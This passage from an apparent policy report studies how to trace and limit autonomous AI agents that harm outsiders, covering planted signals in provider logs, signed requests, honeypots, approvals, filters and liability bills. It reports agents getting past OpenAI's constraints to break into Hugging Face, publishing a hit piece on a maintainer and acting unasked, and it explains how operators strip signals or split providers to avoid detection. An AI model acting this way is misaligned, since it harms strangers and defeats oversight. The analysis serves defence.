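2. The authorised body puts a distinctive signal into a reply, for example the reference code RMA-7T4Q19, and notes when the agent receives it.
3. The agent passes the reply to its model, so the code enters the provider's log next to the operator's account.
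4. The authorised body sends the provider the code and a narrow time window. If it doesn't know which provider to ask, it asks several.
5. The provider searches the sessions that were active in that window. If it finds a match, it can warn the operator, suspend the account, or hand over the operator's details where the law requires it.

When an agent doesn't accept messages, the authorised body has to guess where it will go next and leave the signal there, with a device that records when the agent reads it. This is fairly easy if the agent keeps returning to one person or works through a company's staff list, and harder if it picks its targets from a broad class. Chocron and colleagues did not fully test this indirect version. Neither this version nor direct messaging can trace an agent that acts once and never comes back, as may happen with a cancelled booking.

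A code like RMA-7T4Q19 is an exact-text signal, which the provider finds by searching for the same characters. It works for tracing careless operators, whose agents pass on whatever they read. An operator who wants to hide may have software rewrite incoming text before the agent passes it on, which may alter or remove the code.

For such cases, the researchers use meaning-based signals, such as a topic combined with a tone, or the subject and layout of a web page. The provider runs a small classifier to estimate which of these signals each session contains. Any one signal is common, so the authorised body secretly draws several from a long list, and the provider reports a session only if it contains enough of them.

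### How often the search finds the right session

In simulated chats, the exact-text search found almost every marked session, with almost no false matches. When a second model reworded the messages, only about a fifth of the codes survived. Signals based on meaning were much more robust to rewording.

| Test | Signals planted | Signals needed for a match | Sessions found, text unchanged | Sessions found, text rewritten | False matches |
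|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chats | 20 | 7 | about 100% | over 97% | about 1% |
| Web pages | 5 | 3 | about 100% | 82% | none in about 7,000 |
| Hacking exercises | 7 | 5 | 100% | 84 to 97% | 3.8% |

The hacking figures somewhat overstate the classifier's performance, because the researchers chose its setting after seeing the results. The lower figure for rewritten text is for software that knew the full list of possible signals. Such software also did well against chats with fewer signals. When nine were planted, the search found 92% of the chats if two signals were enough for a match, but only 47% if it needed four.

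Even these low error rates would produce many false matches on a large service. If a million sessions were active in the time window, a rate of 1% would produce about 10,000 false matches alongside the right one, and 3.8% would produce about 38,000. By the 3/*n* rule of thumb, even the web result is consistent with up to about 430. Chocron and colleagues propose that the provider rank the matches and give staff a short list, with no automatic penalties. Repeating the exchange with fresh signals could also reduce false matches. If the errors were independent, three rounds at 1% would leave about one false match in a million sessions.

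But the errors probably aren't independent. In the hacking test, each property appeared to be present in a little over a fifth of unmarked sessions. If the properties occurred independently, five of the seven would appear together in under 1% of sessions, but they did so in 3.8%. Properties of a text tend to occur together, and a session that resembles the signals because of its subject would probably match again in the next round.

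The researchers also measured how much an agent's performance drops when its operator tries to remove the signals. In the hacking exercises, software that tried to strip out exact-text signals cut the agent's success from 23 of 45 attempts to 4, because it also removed information the agent needed. At least half of the signals still got through in most of the places where the researchers had planted them. However, one small model did both the hacking and the filtering, and a better one might remove more signals while losing less of the needed information. The evidence on meaning-based signals is even weaker. Before any attempt to remove them, the agent's success rate was 46% with no signals planted, 50% with three and 21% with five, so random variation could hide a drop caused by removing signals or be mistaken for one.

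In tests with 2,000 to 13,000 sessions, search time grew in proportion to the number of sessions. At that rate, searching a million sessions would take about 77 times as long as searching 13,000, although a provider can divide its logs among many machines. Searching the model's numerical tokens was about twice as fast as searching ordinary text. Searching by meaning also requires running a classifier on every session or reusing internal data the provider saved when the model first read the text.

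### Agents that identify themselves

Agents would be easier to trace if they identified who runs them. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) sets out a draft standard for this. The company behind an agent keeps a secret key and publishes a matching public key at a web address. The agent adds that address and a digital signature to each request it sends, and the website fetches the public key to check the signature. Only someone with the secret key can create a valid signature, but a copied signature may work again on the same site until it expires.

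A valid signature proves who holds the key, but not who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless, or whether anyone authorised the request. If a big company signs for all its users, the victim can tell which company to ask, but not which user was responsible. Knowing the company would still save the authorised body in Chocron's procedure from asking every provider.

At the end of 2025, few agents gave websites a way to verify what they were. Staufer and colleagues found that 7 of the 30 products they studied published stable identifiers and address ranges that a website could check, while 6 presented themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests. For 21 of the 30, they found no documentation that the product told people by default that they were dealing with an AI. These figures are a year old, and more agents may sign their requests now.

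Signing is voluntary, and an agent can drop one address and start again under another. Meunier and Major intend the standard for honest agents that want websites to recognise them. *FP-Agent* (2026) concludes that voluntary schemes are ineffective against browsing agents that don't identify themselves. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) points out that an ordinary script can use an agent's identity, so a signature doesn't prove that an AI is involved either.

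### Decoys that attract agents

A decoy server has no legitimate visitors, so whatever connects to it is probably looking for something to attack. Telling AI agents from simpler programs is difficult. *LLM Agent Honeypot* (2024) describes an early attempt, in which researchers hid instructions in the decoy's text that a language model might follow and timed the replies. Their own test agents typically answered within 1.7 seconds, while a person needs several seconds to read and type. But most of the attacks on the public decoy came from bots of every kind that were just as fast, so speed could rule out a person without showing that a language model was present.

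*Say Shibboleth* (2026) reports that hidden instructions are also becoming less effective, because developers increasingly train models to ignore them. It also cites an attacking agent that recognised common decoys in 97% of cases when its prompt described what to look for, and in 19% when it didn't. Newer decoy systems add fake files and services in response to what the intruding agent has done so far.

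Decoys catch real agents, as Symantec's did. They are also good places to leave a signal for a provider to search for, because the defender controls anything the agent reads there. But a decoy attracts only agents that search widely. An agent that has already targeted one maintainer or one former partner has no reason to visit it.

### Watching from outside

Public records can show what agents are becoming able to do. The UK AI Security Institute piloted its count of agent tools with Britain's financial authorities to track the spread of tools that make payments. Unofficial tools can give some warning of what AI companies will later build in. A Google Calendar tool appeared on GitHub in December 2024, four months before Anthropic added its own and eight months before OpenAI did. The addresses behind some of the downloads gave rough locations, about half of them in the United States. Download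 records don't show whom an agent acted on, so this method is more useful for deciding where to look for harm than for detecting it.

Incident reports can connect an act with its operator, but only if whoever knows about the act tells others, and experience so far is discouraging. In September 2026, Axios reported that OpenAI had acknowledged only the incident on the German wiki, although researchers had also found agents' messages on other sites. The company promised a framework for disclosing similar events within weeks. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the researchers' report, said that OpenAI should have disclosed the wiki incident immediately. Nobody had traced most of the newer sites to a company, so it is unclear how many of the other cases OpenAI was responsible for disclosing.

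Volunteers found many of those sites with simple methods. Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher in Germany, gave the published data to his AI agent and told it to search for the odd names the agents had given themselves and phrases they had reused. He belongs to an online group called Swarmchasers, which says it has traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites. Most finds consist of a handful of posts, and many lack independent confirmation.

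Nolan reports that other researchers traced the agents to simple text-sharing sites, where the agents had exchanged more than 100 messages about a task on cancer statistics in Iowa. Vanderbilt University's public record of page requests contained the agents' queries to an FBI database, along with one person's access key.

This kind of tracing works because the agents are alike enough to reuse the same names and phrases, which a single search can find. That similarity also makes their correlated choices dangerous. Tracing fails when agents act in private messages or write in their owners' different styles. The evidence is also easy to fake, since anyone can copy a phrase after researchers publish it. The volunteers could read what the agents had written but could not tell who was running them.

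### Who would notice a pile-on?

Suppose 300 agents with 300 different owners each publish one hostile post about the same person in a day. Chocron's procedure would need up to 300 searches and would find 300 operators, each responsible for one post. Chocron and colleagues acknowledge that they traced one session at a time, and that tracing a campaign across many agents or accounts would require combining the results. Decoys would attract none of these agents, and tool download counts would barely change.

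Providers could notice a pile-on if they counted posts by target. If agents wrote about 300 posts about one person in a day, and three providers each hosted a third of the agents, each provider would have about 100 of the posts in its logs. That would stand out for a private person who normally attracts none, so no provider would need the others' data. Pooling data matters more when a pile-on is small or the agents use many providers, because 30 posts spread evenly over ten providers would leave only three in each provider's logs.

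Nearly all the products in Staufer's index use GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so a few companies' logs could cover most of them. Companies that host open-weight models for others would also have to take part, since many of the criminals described earlier used Chinese models. All these companies would have to recognise when an email address, a username and a full name belong to the same person, and distinguish agents that act against a politician from the far larger number that summarise news about one. The logs contain the model's requests to send or publish something, so a provider could count those and ignore mentions alone.

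A social network or code-sharing site can count every post about a person on its own pages, whichever model wrote it, including posts from agents on home computers, which no provider can see. The platform often can't tell an agent from a person, but 300 hostile posts about one person in a day are a reason to act either way. If the agents signed their requests, the platform could also see whether most came from one service, and ask that company whether a recent update had gone wrong.

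No platform would see the whole of a pile-on spread across email, social media and the phone; only the victim receives all of it. A practical arrangement would therefore start with the victim's report. Platforms and providers would then check their own records for that one name, without pooling data about everyone else.

### What providers cannot see

An agent that runs on an open-weight model at home leaves no provider's log to search, and Chocron and colleagues exclude it from their procedure. The procedure does cover open-weight models that a company hosts, because those calls still go through a customer's account. The lack of provider logs matters most for agents that spread by themselves. In the self-copying experiment, every copy was an open-weight model running on the machine the agent had just taken over, so no provider would have had a record of what the copies did.

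Chocron and colleagues argue that even malicious operators usually depend on hosted models, because these are more capable and easier to use. One of their examples is a lone operator who used Claude Code and GPT-4.1 to break into several Mexican government bodies. The known cases support this argument, but providers' logs are one of the main ways such cases are discovered. The test with 300 servers also showed that attackers lose fairly little by switching to an open-weight model.

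Operators can also split their calls among providers, as MJ Rathbun's operator did. A search for an exact-text signal can still work, because one logged call containing the code is enough to identify an account. A search for a meaning-based signal is more likely to fail, because each provider may receive too few calls for a match.

A correct match can also lead to the wrong person if a criminal runs the agent on a stolen login. The provider could still use the match to shut off the agent and warn the customer whose login was stolen, but the criminal would remain unknown.

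### The privacy objection

These searches work only if providers keep records of what their customers' agents read and write, often including private email, and are prepared to search them for an outside body. The technique works whether or not the agent has harmed anyone. A government could reply to an agent that publishes criticism of it, then ask the provider which customer's account received the reply.

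Chocron and colleagues address this by limiting the search. Operators don't have to register beforehand or reveal who they are in normal use. The provider searches the logs itself, so the authorised body never gets access to them. That body must prove its identity and give a legitimate reason, and the provider limits the number of requests and records them for later audit.

These limits largely address the fear of constant surveillance, but they protect less well against abuse by the authorities, because the design assumes that the provider handles requests faithfully and can refuse illegitimate ones. A provider may have little choice when the request comes from the government of a country where it does business. False matches are a further problem because staff may see the sessions of customers unconnected to the case, though an exact-text search exposes far fewer of these customers than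 a meaning-based one.

Slow investigations let offenders escape, but they also discourage trivial and vindictive requests. Cheaper searches remove some of that discouragement and make more people worth tracing, just as cheaper attacks make more people worth attacking.

Signed requests also raise a privacy concern, because they let websites recognise the same agent on every visit. The signature on a large company's agent identifies only the company, so its customers can't be told apart, but someone who runs an agent at home and signs with their own web address can be recognised on every site the agent visits. Meunier and Major's draft allows that person to leave requests unsigned or change address, but someone who uses an agent to harass others may do the same.

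Counting by target would intrude the most, because providers would have to examine every customer's calls continuously and record whom their agents contact. Even the totals could be revealing, for example if they showed a sudden rise in messages to one clinic or lawyer. A search that starts from a complaint exposes much less, but it can't start until somebody has noticed the harm.

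## Limiting the harm: prices, permissions, platforms and law

Tracing an agent usually starts after it has harmed somebody, but limits can be in place before then. An operator can restrict what an agent does, and a provider can restrict what an account does. A target can refuse contact, charge for it, or repair the weakness that an agent would use. The law can make someone pay for the harm afterwards, which gives them a reason to be careful beforehand.

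No limit covers every kind of harm. In the table, "no operator in charge" means agents whose owners have forgotten them and agents that have spread to other machines.

| Limit | Operator intends harm | Operator is careless | No operator in charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending cap | No | Partly | Forgotten agents only |
| Expiry date | No | Partly | Forgotten agents only |
| Approval before contacting strangers | No | Yes | Forgotten agents only |
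| Provider's filters and suspensions | Partly | Partly | Only if a provider hosts the model |
| Target's rules about agents | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Charge for each contact | Mass messages only | Mass messages only | Mass messages only |
| Repair of weak systems | Break-ins only | Break-ins only | Break-ins only |
| Legal liability | If someone can trace the operator | If someone can trace the operator | Forgotten agents, if someone can trace the owner |

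### Limits that an operator can set

Much of the safety advice for OpenClaw protects the operator. Isolation keeps an agent away from its owner's files and passwords, but an isolated agent can still write to strangers. MJ Rathbun ran on its own virtual machine with its own accounts, which kept its operator's data safe but didn't protect Shambaugh. To protect outsiders, an operator has to limit what the agent sends out.

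An operator can easily cap an agent's spending by prepaying a fixed amount, so that the agent stops when the money runs out. This protects the operator from a large bill, but it's a poor limit on harm to others because the same money buys very different amounts of activity depending on the model, and it buys more whenever prices fall. At the prices given earlier, $10 pays for 200 messages of 1,000 tokens from Fable 5, or about 7,600 from DeepSeek's V4-Flash.

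A cap on actions would track harm more closely. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that agents could have their own currency, partly to shield the ordinary economy from economic crashes among agents. People might exchange ordinary money for this currency and use it to buy computing power or a "real-world action budget". An operator could then buy, say, 50 messages to strangers a week, and switching to a cheaper model wouldn't raise that number. This is only a proposal, and someone other than the agent would have to keep count.

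An expiry date stops an agent unless its owner renews it. Suppose people run a million agents and abandon 1% of them, or 10,000, each month. If abandoned agents keep running for two years on average, there will eventually be about 240,000 of them running at any time. If every agent expires after 30 days, the number can't be much above 10,000. An expiry date would have done little about MJ Rathbun, which ran for only six days after the attack. The agent also has to be unable to change its expiry date, since an agent with its owner's full privileges may be able to change its own settings.

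An approval step lets the owner see the target before the agent acts, because the software holds each message, post or cancellation until the owner clicks a button. Bird would have seen a request to cancel somebody else's place at the gym. In February 2026, Jack Luo, a computer science student, found that his OpenClaw agent had made him a profile on MoltMatch, an experimental dating site for agents, and was screening possible matches without his explicit direction. Requiring his approval before the agent published the profile would have stopped that too.

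Approving each outside target would take most owners little time. On the assumptions used earlier, an agent running around the clock chooses about 29 outside targets a day. At ten seconds each, the owner would spend about five minutes a day on approvals. An agent that sends 100,000 messages a day would need more than 11 days of clicking for each day's work, so requiring approval also limits how fast an agent can act. Tomašev and colleagues expect that people often won't be able to oversee agents in real time, and they want guardrails in place beforehand.

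Requiring an owner's approval doesn't work when the owner doesn't want to be asked. MJ Rathbun's operator had told the agent not to ask, and would probably have switched approval off. Other owners will approve requests without reading them. OpenClaw 2.0 addresses a narrower problem, scheduled jobs that gradually start doing something different. According to TechSpot, its one-time approvals expire when an automation's behaviour changes.

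### Easier to install, but not safe by default

Careless operators rarely change settings, so defaults matter most for them. TechSpot reports that OpenClaw 2.0 hides passwords from the model, shows where a plugin comes from before installation, and can restrict file access to the working folder. But isolation is still off by default. The Register, a technology news site, criticized the release for making OpenClaw easier to install and run without making it secure by default. It also noted that OpenClaw stores passwords and keys unencrypted.

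*Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (Zheng, Tan and Lin, 2026) describes why such users don't fix this themselves. Many don't know about the risks, those who do often can't find out what to change, and those who find out may lack the skill to change it. Zheng and colleagues wrote an add-on that checks the settings and guides users through repairs, but users still have to know it exists and install it.

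The default protections also performed badly in tests. Zheng and colleagues cite an evaluation of 47 attack scenarios in which OpenClaw's defences succeeded only 17% of the time on average. They also cite an audit of the software, then called Clawdbot, in which it passed 58.9% of the tests overall but none of those on misunderstood intentions and unsafe assumptions. The audit matters more for outsiders, because a wrong assumption about what the owner wants can lead an agent to target a stranger even without an attacker. Both tests predate version 2.0, so their results may not apply to it.

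Safer defaults make an agent less useful. A researcher quoted by Fortune (2026) calls this the fundamental tension, because greater access makes an agent both more interesting and more dangerous. A developer who turns on isolation and approval for everyone may lose users to a rival that doesn't. A reasonable compromise would be to let agents read freely but have them ask the owner before they first contact anyone new. This would interrupt the owner much less than approving every action and still reveal most unexpected targets.

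### The case against fully autonomous agents

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, argue that some agents shouldn't exist. The lead author is Margaret Mitchell, not the Melanie Mitchell mentioned earlier in the debate with Stuart Russell. She and her co-authors worked at Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents broke into the following year.

They rank systems on five levels by how much the model controls:

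1. The program prints the model's output, and nothing else depends on it.
2. The model chooses between paths that a programmer has written.
3. The model chooses a tool and the values to give it.
4. The model decides which tools to use, when and how, and whether to continue, but people decide which tools exist.
5. The model writes new code and runs it, so it isn't confined to the tools people gave it.

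Only the fifth level is fully autonomous. Mitchell and colleagues argue that people give up more control at each level, and that an error at one step carries over into the next. They accept that an agent that needs less guidance can help with more. But they think the risks at the fifth level, especially to people's safety, are too great, and they prefer semi-autonomous systems that leave people some control.

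The argument is stronger for many agents than for one. No test of ordinary size can rule out very rare failures, and nobody decides how many agents people run. If developers stopped at the fourth level, outsiders would depend less on millions of operators each being careful.

But recorded cases suggest that the proposed ban draws the line in the wrong place. The gym agent needed only to send a request that the website would accept to remove a stranger from the waiting list, and MJ Rathbun needed only to search, write and publish. A fourth-level agent with a browser and a blog could have done both. The Hugging Face agents did write and run their own code, so the ban would probably have prevented that attack. But a system is only semi-autonomous if its limits hold, and those agents got past the constraints OpenAI had set beforehand, which were no internet access and one permitted flaw.

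A rule limiting an agent's targets, for example to people its operator had approved, would have suited the gym and matplotlib cases better than a ban. A ban would also come late, because OpenClaw can already run any command its owner can, and anyone can copy it for free.

### What a provider can do

A provider can change the behaviour of many agents at once without any action by their operators. It can withdraw a faulty update or add safeguards around the model. Such safeguards made a large difference when OpenAI repeated its hacking test.

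Rate limits are less precise because they count tokens or requests, not targets. An idle agent can use 4.8 million tokens a day on its checks, enough to write 4,800 messages of 1,000 tokens each. A token limit low enough to stop mass mailing would therefore also stop some idle agents. A provider could instead limit requests to send messages, but only if it recognised which of each operator's tools send them.

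Misuse filters check what customers send to the model for harmful requests, and a provider can suspend an account that keeps making them. Anthropic's 832 bans for hacking-related misuse show that providers catch some offenders, but not what share they catch. The earlier cases showed that attackers can get round a filter with a false story, a more permissive model or a stolen account. MJ Rathbun's operator split the work among providers, so suspending one account might only have sent more calls to the others.

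Filters also miss careless agents, whose individual requests may look harmless. For example, a filter can't detect that an agent is cancelling someone else's gym booking without data on whose booking it is.

Providers could do more about forgotten agents. Calls that arrive every 30 minutes for months are easy to spot in a log. The provider could email the account holder once a month and pause the calls if nobody replied. This would act as an expiry date that the agent couldn't remove. It would not work for an agent running on an open-weight model at home.

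### What a target can refuse or repair

Open-source projects were among the first targets to write rules about agents. Matplotlib's *Contributing guide*, as of June 2026, bars agents from opening issues, submitting changes or posting comments. People may use AI to understand the code or get ideas, but not to solve problems they couldn't solve without it, and they must fully understand what they submit. The project rejects AI-generated changes submitted for tasks reserved for beginners. It may ban people whose irresponsible use of AI harms the project, or report them to GitHub.

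The requirement to understand the code makes senders spend time on each change, which agents had let them avoid. An agent can produce a change for a few cents, while a volunteer may need half an hour to review it. SunPy's *AI Usage*, the policy of a project for solar physics software, says that AI must not shift disproportionate effort onto the project and asks people not to submit work from fully automated tools.

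Other projects have different rules. The Carpentries' *Generative AI Contributions Policy* bars agents because no person reviews what they do after the initial setup. NumPy's *AI Policy* makes submitters responsible for their code, however they produced it, and requires them to disclose AI use and explain the code themselves. Python's *Guidelines for using AI tools* let maintainers close unproductive contributions and block repeat offenders, whether or not they used AI. Maintainers therefore don't have to prove that an agent was involved, but they do have to read a contribution before judging it.

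The MJ Rathbun case was also an unplanned test of Matplotlib's rule. In November 2025, before the case, Matplotlib already told contributors who used AI to make sure they fully understood their changes. The rule kept the agent's code out, but enforcing it provoked the attack on Shambaugh. In his reply to the agent, Shambaugh wrote that the maintainers knew the requirement had drawbacks and would adapt it as AI became more reliable.

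Banning an account does little to an operator who can open another. In The Decoder's *Developer targeted by AI hit piece warns society cannot handle AI agents*, Shambaugh warns that someone who could once harass a few people can now reach thousands by running a hundred agents. A project can ban all of those agents from its own pages but can't stop them from publishing elsewhere.

Fixing a flaw in a system works against any agent that would exploit it, regardless of the agent's model or its operator's intent. If the gym's software had checked who was cancelling, both Bird's agent and a thief's would have failed. Most of the known criminal campaigns also relied on flaws that somebody had already found. Repairs have to come quickly, because exploit_agent worked out how to attack by using the updates that fixed the flaws. Repairs don't help against pile-ons or insulting blog posts, because these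 don't depend on a flaw in the system.

### A charge for each contact

A target, or the platform that carries messages to it, could charge the sender for each contact. At one cent per message, sending 20 messages a day would cost a person 20 cents, while the 100,000 a day sent by an agent would cost $1,000.

The charge changes who is worth contacting. Writing 100,000 messages a day, each 1,000 tokens long, costs about $132 at DeepSeek's peak price, and the charge raises the sender's daily cost to about $1,132. If one message in 10,000 succeeds, each of the day's ten successes has to bring in more than about $113 to cover that cost, compared with about $13 without the charge.

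But 20 cents a day is $73 a year, which is a lot for something that used to be free, and a hospital that sends 100,000 appointment reminders pays as much as a spammer. It would be fairer to require a deposit of, say, 10 cents per message, which the recipient returns if the message was welcome. The person and the hospital would then pay almost nothing, while an agent that sends 100,000 messages a day, of which 1% are welcome, would lose $9,900 a day. However, recipients can refuse to return the deposit out of spite, or out of greed if they get the money.

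Thieves could avoid either version by using hijacked accounts. Twenty messages from each of 5,000 accounts would still reach 100,000 people, and each account holder would lose only 20 cents and might never notice. Charges would also do little to prevent break-ins. The Cairn hacker tried about 1,200 shops on a budget of about $5,000, and a charge of one cent per shop would have added $12.

A flat charge would not prevent a pile-on either. When 5,800 agents write to the same plumber, each customer pays one cent, and 300 agents that post about one person pay $3 in total. A charge that rose with the number of recent messages to the same target would discourage later messages if the agents checked the price first. But agents that think alike might then all move to the same second plumber, much as the warned agents all stayed on the same road.

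Limits on individual agents have the same gap, because every agent in a pile-on can stay within its budget, have its owner's approval and break no rule. SIPRI's essay notes that no framework requires laboratories to test how their agents interact with those of other laboratories. It proposes neutral sites for such tests and shared norms for how agents treat each other. Increasing the number of agents gradually, as Crawley and Tanaka suggest, would also help, but only where someone controls that number.

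### Who pays when nobody intended the harm

Using agents to break into computers is already illegal. Cases in which the operator meant no harm are harder. Under the ordinary rule of negligence, a victim has to show that someone failed to take reasonable care, while under strict liability the responsible person pays even if they were careful. In either case, somebody first has to link the act to an operator or a developer.

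One position is that operators should be liable for their agents as they would be for any tool. The operator picks the model, writes the instructions, grants the access and benefits from the results. The operator is also the only person who can easily switch off a particular agent. If careless operators had to pay damages, more of them would set limits, and courts could apply rules they already know.

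MJ Rathbun's operator fits this position well, because the operator wrote or accepted a combative persona, told the agent not to ask questions, and left it running after the attack. The gym case is less clear, because a tool doesn't normally find a new person to act on, and Bird may not have foreseen that his assistant would cancel a stranger's place. An employee may be a better comparison. Many legal systems make employers pay for harm that employees do in the course of their work, even if the employer never ordered it. After the publicity in 2026, the next owner will find it harder to say that nobody could have expected such harm.

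The case for making developers pay is that they can prevent far more harm than operators can. Unlike an operator, a developer can inspect a model and notice that an update has made it 100 times as likely to go wrong, and a developer's fix reaches every customer. Developers also usually have more money than private operators to compensate victims.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI policy, has written two model bills for American states along these lines. The strict liability bill (Future of Life Institute, 2026) would make frontier developers pay for catastrophic harm without requiring the victim to prove negligence, a defect or a lack of human control. It would not cover the harm in most of the cases here, because losing a gym place is not a catastrophe, even if it happens to ten thousand different people.

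The Future of Life Institute's other bill (2026), on product liability, would treat the developer as the model's manufacturer unless someone else had altered the model substantially and unforeseeably. Developers, distributors and the organisations that deploy a model could be jointly and severally liable. A victim could then normally collect the full amount from any of them, and they would divide the cost among themselves according to how much each contributed. This would help someone like Shambaugh, who couldn't identify the operator. But MJ Rathbun used models from several providers, so Shambaugh would still have had to find out which model wrote the post.

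The Hugging Face case doesn't help to choose between operators and developers, because OpenAI was both.

Lawsuits also work badly for small losses. Few people will sue over $100, even if agents have taken the same amount from thousands of others. A regulator that can fine a company for the total loss doesn't need each victim to sue.

### Rules in force and rules proposed

In March 2026 the Chinese authorities moved to keep OpenClaw off office computers at government agencies, state-owned enterprises and banks, citing leaks, unauthorised deletion of data and heavy energy use. China's computer emergency response centre also issued a security alert about OpenClaw, according to Zheng and colleagues. Meanwhile, local governments in several technology and manufacturing centres announced support for businesses built on it. Public accounts of the restrictions date from March, so it's unclear how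 strictly the authorities enforce them now.

The restrictions reduce the number of careless operators inside some important institutions. They mainly protect those institutions' own data and don't stop employees from running an agent at home.

The European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the EU's AI Office has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026 (Jahangir, 2026, *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*). The office can demand information and impose fines. About three weeks after these powers took effect, the European Commission began asking companies, reportedly including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, about their safety practices.

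The Commission has withdrawn a proposed directive on AI liability, so victims have to rely on more general law for compensation. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, says the AI Act is enough to deal with autonomous agents. Several members of the European Parliament disagree. According to Jahangir's guest Risto Uuk, of the Future of Life Institute, they argue that recent incidents have revealed gaps, including harm that companies cause while testing models.

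The recommendations in a case study by Singapore's IMDA are advisory. An operator who ignores them faces no penalty for doing so, although ordinary law still applies to any damage.

In the United States, the Trump administration has preferred lawsuits to new safety rules. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, expects this to lead to disputes over who pays. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reports that experts doubt existing law covers agents that act on their own. The administration has since moved some way towards rules, with a White House body called the SI Force telling frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December.

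Members of Congress have proposed several answers:

- Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, called for new AI rules at a hearing on 30 September, against the position of the White House and much of his party, as Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports. He and the Democrat Chris Murphy then introduced a bill that would make both operators and developers criminally and civilly liable when agents hack, according to Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*.
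- Lori Trahan, a Democratic representative, drafted the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for outsiders to sue developers over harm done by agents, according to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*.
- The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties.

The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) announced its outline on 19 November. The outline includes civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models, and it would let states adopt stronger rules. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the sponsors, two Democrats and one Republican, had a discussion draft by 4 December. The draft would also put government evaluators inside AI companies.

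None of these proposals is law. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed by then will have to start again. Hashim and colleagues consider delay the SAFE AI Act's biggest problem, because most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. Even if the bill became law in January 2027, those measures wouldn't take effect until the middle of 2028.

The word "unintended" could also cause trouble in court. If MJ Rathbun's operator ordered the attack, the developer could argue that the attack was intended and the operator should pay. If the operator denied ordering it, the victim would need the logs to find out who was right, and the developer would hold some of them. The act would also have to cover the developers of the Chinese models that many attackers use, and an American court might struggle to collect damages from them.

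### The burden on useful agents

Critics argue that all these limits burden useful agents while determined attackers switch to open-weight models. Harm is rare among ordinary agents, so even an accurate filter blocks mostly harmless actions. Suppose one action in a million would harm somebody, and a filter catches 90% of those while wrongly blocking 0.1% of the rest. It would then block about 1,100 harmless actions for each harmful one it stops. Hugging Face ran into this problem when hosted models blocked its investigation of the break-in.

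Attackers lose fairly little by switching to the best open-weight model. It succeeded less often in the test on 300 servers, so by the cost rule, if each attempt costs the same, a victim has to be worth about 30% more to justify an attack. If value is spread as in the earlier example, this protects only about a quarter of the people who would otherwise be worth attacking.

But most known attackers haven't switched, and BOSSAI's operator got worse results after switching. The 30% figure may therefore understate how much a provider's refusal hinders an attacker, though careful attackers who run their own models are less likely to appear in the case reports.

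The criticism also leaves out operators who cause harm by accident. Bird wasn't trying to get round a safeguard, and an approval request would probably have saved the stranger's place. The owner whose agent repeatedly answered the same emails would presumably have welcomed a limit. If careless operators greatly outnumber criminals, as seems likely from the earlier figures, defaults can prevent a good deal of accidental harm even if no criminal uses them.

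Against determined attackers, limits at the target are more promising because they work the same way whichever model the attacker uses. They also don't block useful agents, as long as the target fixes a flaw instead of banning agents altogether. But the burden then falls on the gym or the volunteer maintainer, who gained nothing from the agent.
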